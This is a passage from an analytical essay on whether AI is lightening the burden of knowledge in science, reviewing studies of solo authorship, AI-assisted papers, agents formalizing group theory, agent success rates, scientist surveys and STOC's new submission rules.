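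These authors do not seem to have used working alone to explore new topics. Their solo papers were about as close to their earlier joint work as other researchers' new joint papers were to theirs. The solo papers also covered a 23 percent narrower range of topics than papers by people who kept writing with others, and shifted towards computational work by a tiny 0.04 standard deviations. Matsui interprets the findings as a sign that AI supplies labour that co-authors used to provide, such as coding and data analysis. If AI were supplying knowledge of unfamiliar fields, solo authors should be covering a wider range of topics.

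The 23 percent figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It compares two groups of authors only after 2022, and solo work may always have been narrower because co-authors bring their own interests.

### How much can ChatGPT's release date explain?

Researchers rarely disclose how they used AI in their papers, so Matsui dates the change by the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By then, researchers had already written most of the peer-reviewed papers published in early 2023, so any effect of AI should have appeared gradually, and first in preprints, which researchers post without waiting for reviewers. The rebound is indeed largest in preprints. But a surge of low-quality, AI-generated papers would produce the same pattern, and Matsui did not measure the quality of the new solo papers.

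Large collaborations on Covid-19 were winding down at about the same time, which would raise the share of solo papers even without AI. Matsui replies that if this explained the rise, the fields where solo authorship fell most during the pandemic should have recovered most. But solo authorship in chemistry fell sharply and did not recover, while mathematics had no dip and one of the larger breaks in trend.

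It is harder to rule out that changes in the database produced the result. Matsui's source, OpenAlex, moved away from Microsoft Academic Graph at the end of 2021 and has changed how it identifies authors. Following the same journals over time removes some of this problem, but it doesn't correct for changes in how OpenAlex recorded authors within those journals. Matsui describes the evidence as correlational. Solo papers are still a small minority, and their share is far below what it once was, so the long growth of teams has hardly begun to reverse.

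### Do AI users have smaller teams and wider interests?

A more direct approach is to look for papers that AI helped to write. In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the wording of 144,930 articles to estimate how much of each one AI had substantially modified. Articles that AI appeared to have modified more tended to have smaller and less experienced teams, although the evidence on team size was weaker for the Nature journals than for the PLoS journals. The sample excludes solo papers, so Matsui's result cannot explain this pattern.

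However, the direction of cause and effect is unclear, as younger researchers may be keener to use AI. The score may also reflect differences in English proficiency or professional editing, and it was above zero even before ChatGPT existed. Better prose is also weak evidence that AI eases the burden of knowledge, because researchers can write better English without knowing more about their field.

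Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, find no clear effect of AI. In a random sample of 47,959 articles from six fields, teams grew by 37 percent between 2010 and 2022. Over the same period, the topics of individual papers became slightly narrower, while the range of work they cited stayed the same or widened a little. After 2022 there was no consistent departure from these trends. Subfields that already used AI heavily did not change in a clearly different way from the rest.

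This is compatible with more people writing alone, because a small increase in solo papers barely changes the average team size. If 10 papers in 100 have one author and the other 90 average five, the overall average is 4.6. With 12 solo papers, it is 4.52. Matsui does find that average team size stopped growing or fell in most fields, but less uniformly. Nee and colleagues have only 500 articles per field per year, so they could easily miss a change of that size.

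Nee and colleagues also measured the breadth of individual researchers, using the topics each had published on in the previous five years. On a scale from 0 to 1, established researchers' breadth was 0.033 higher in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014. More than half of that increase had occurred by 2019–2022. When they counted only each person's last ten papers, the increase fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. People who publish more papers cover more topics, so some of the apparent broadening may only reflect higher output.

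In the same study, one standard deviation more experience in a paper's subfield was associated with an 8.2 percent higher score on a measure of the paper's citations. For broader experience, the increase was 1.8 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. If this carried over to the number of ideas people have, β in Jones's model would be small, and an AI system that gave everyone more breadth would do little for growth. But it may not carry over, because citations to one paper don't measure how many ideas people have. The comparison also holds team size constant, so it leaves out the advantage of needing fewer colleagues.

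### Has anyone started sooner?

It is too early to know whether AI can lift the burden of knowledge. American science students typically take almost seven years after starting graduate school to finish a doctorate, so most of those who enrolled when ChatGPT came out will not finish until about 2029. The less experienced teams that Zhang and colleagues found could be a first sign that researchers are starting earlier, but they could just as well reflect who likes writing with AI.

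AI might even make researchers take longer to become independent. Junior researchers learn partly by analysing data and drafting papers for senior ones. Matsui finds that long-established researchers are also returning to solo work, and warns that this training may suffer if senior researchers give those tasks to AI. Students could then publish their first paper earlier but take longer to learn how to judge papers.

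### Agents that take on the specialists' work

AI agents have already worked through more of one subject than most specialists ever will. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

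Working through the articles, the agents exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record and many minor errors. The most serious was a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the final proof takes a different route. The project also produced a new result in group theory.

A human team would have needed specialists in many parts of the subject to do this. But the agents were following a proof that people had already found, which takes less originality than finding one. The work also involved 31 human contributors, eight of them with a mathematical role, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

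The new proof does little to make the subject easier to learn. It has 43.1 million lines of code, which would take about four years to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Four mathematicians had earlier condensed the classification into a 350-page overview, according to Scientific American. A student can learn from the overview, whereas the Lean version mainly lets people rely on the theorem without studying its proof.

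Some specialists in formalizing mathematics worry about doing too much of it too fast. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think a coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery, but warn that a badly executed one would probably do lasting damage.

Agents are less reliable at everyday research. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) cover tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main ones:

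| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. The tasks are also sorted by length, not by how much someone must know to do them.

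How much time agents save depends on how long it takes to find their failures. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten three-hour tasks, spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures from scratch. At a success rate of 46 percent, this takes about 21 hours, compared with 30 without agents. At 79 percent it takes about 11 hours, and at 25 percent it takes 27.5, which is barely worthwhile. The researcher also has to know enough to recognise a failure.

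OpenAI's staff seem to value AI agents partly as a substitute for colleagues. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents. But people still choose what to work on and which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

### More ideas than laboratories can test

Scientists outside AI companies also report that AI saves them a lot of time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

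The savings have not reached every stage of the work. About 44 percent of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage in the past two years, and 41 percent said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These are respondents' impressions, and Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the online panels used for recruitment may have attracted unusually frequent AI users.

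AI can add to the backlog of untested hypotheses without increasing discoveries. If a laboratory thinks of 10 hypotheses a month and can test only 10, doubling the number of hypotheses with AI leaves 10 untested every month. The extra hypotheses are useful only if the laboratory can pick the better ones to test. If 2 of the 20 are correct, testing 10 at random will find one on average, while testing the top 10 from a perfect ranking would find both.

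In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, says that it did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, but that many seem worth considering. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank them. If so, AI could raise the number of discoveries without extra experiments. Scannell similarly argued that in drug development, a better laboratory test may be worth more than a cheaper one.

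Checking AI's output also takes time. Almost nine in ten of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. Most still spent a quarter or less, so checking does not cancel the benefit. But the work involved varies a lot between fields. A computer can check a proof, while biologists may have to make a protein and test it in living cells to check a prediction. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate some chemistry experiments but little else, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

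Even if AI removed the burden of knowledge completely, the pace of discovery could stay almost unchanged in fields where experiments are slow. A biologist who had learned everything known about cells would still have to wait for them to grow.

Judging AI's answers, on the other hand, does take knowledge. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed greater scientific expertise. This suggests that people can't yet leave the difficult parts entirely to AI, although hard questions would need more discussion with a human colleague too.

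The same scientists often asked ChatGPT to suggest what to investigate. In Jones's terms, this use is more promising than help with writing because it could supply ideas that narrow specialists miss.

Those ideas may not be varied. In the Google survey, most respondents said AI had given them more access to other disciplines, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) finds that scientists who use AI are more productive but that the range of topics studied is 4.63 percent narrower.

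Researchers can each work on a wider range of topics while their field as a whole covers fewer. If a chemist and a physician both use AI to move into predicting protein structures, each learns something new, but the two now study one topic instead of two. A narrowing of less than 5 percent is small, and it may partly reflect that AI works best where data is already plentiful. The productivity difference may partly reflect who adopts AI, since energetic researchers tend to try new tools first.

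### Results that their authors cannot explain

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out rules for the 2027 edition of STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. The organisers write that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. This is close to what lifting the burden of knowledge would look like, with people advancing a field without first learning what is already known in it.

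The organisers expect that such authors could not answer basic questions about their papers or suggest what to study next, so each submission must include a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI for the research and the slides, but not for the presentation. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone.

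The conference also limits each author to five papers, because results that take little effort to produce still take a lot of work to review. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the limit, STOC's public list shows 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, compared with about 8 if there had been 800 submissions. Members can share the work with outside reviewers and use AI to check proofs, but they still have to decide which results matter.

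Some of the burden has therefore moved from authors to reviewers. An author who skips months of study leaves the reviewer to work out how the result fits into the field. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar problem across science and puts the validation of AI-generated ideas first among the questions facing policymakers and funders.

People will remain a bottleneck for as long as AI can't also choose good problems and judge the answers, and faster discovery will give the people who make those choices more to learn every year. If AI could do both, human understanding would no longer limit the pace of discovery, although people would understand a shrinking share of what was known.

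AI may also speed up that learning, since the same systems that prove theorems can explain them. One sign would be researchers giving good talks about fields they had entered only a few months earlier. Recordings of STOC talks would be a useful place to look for such cases, but the organisers do not plan to make them public.
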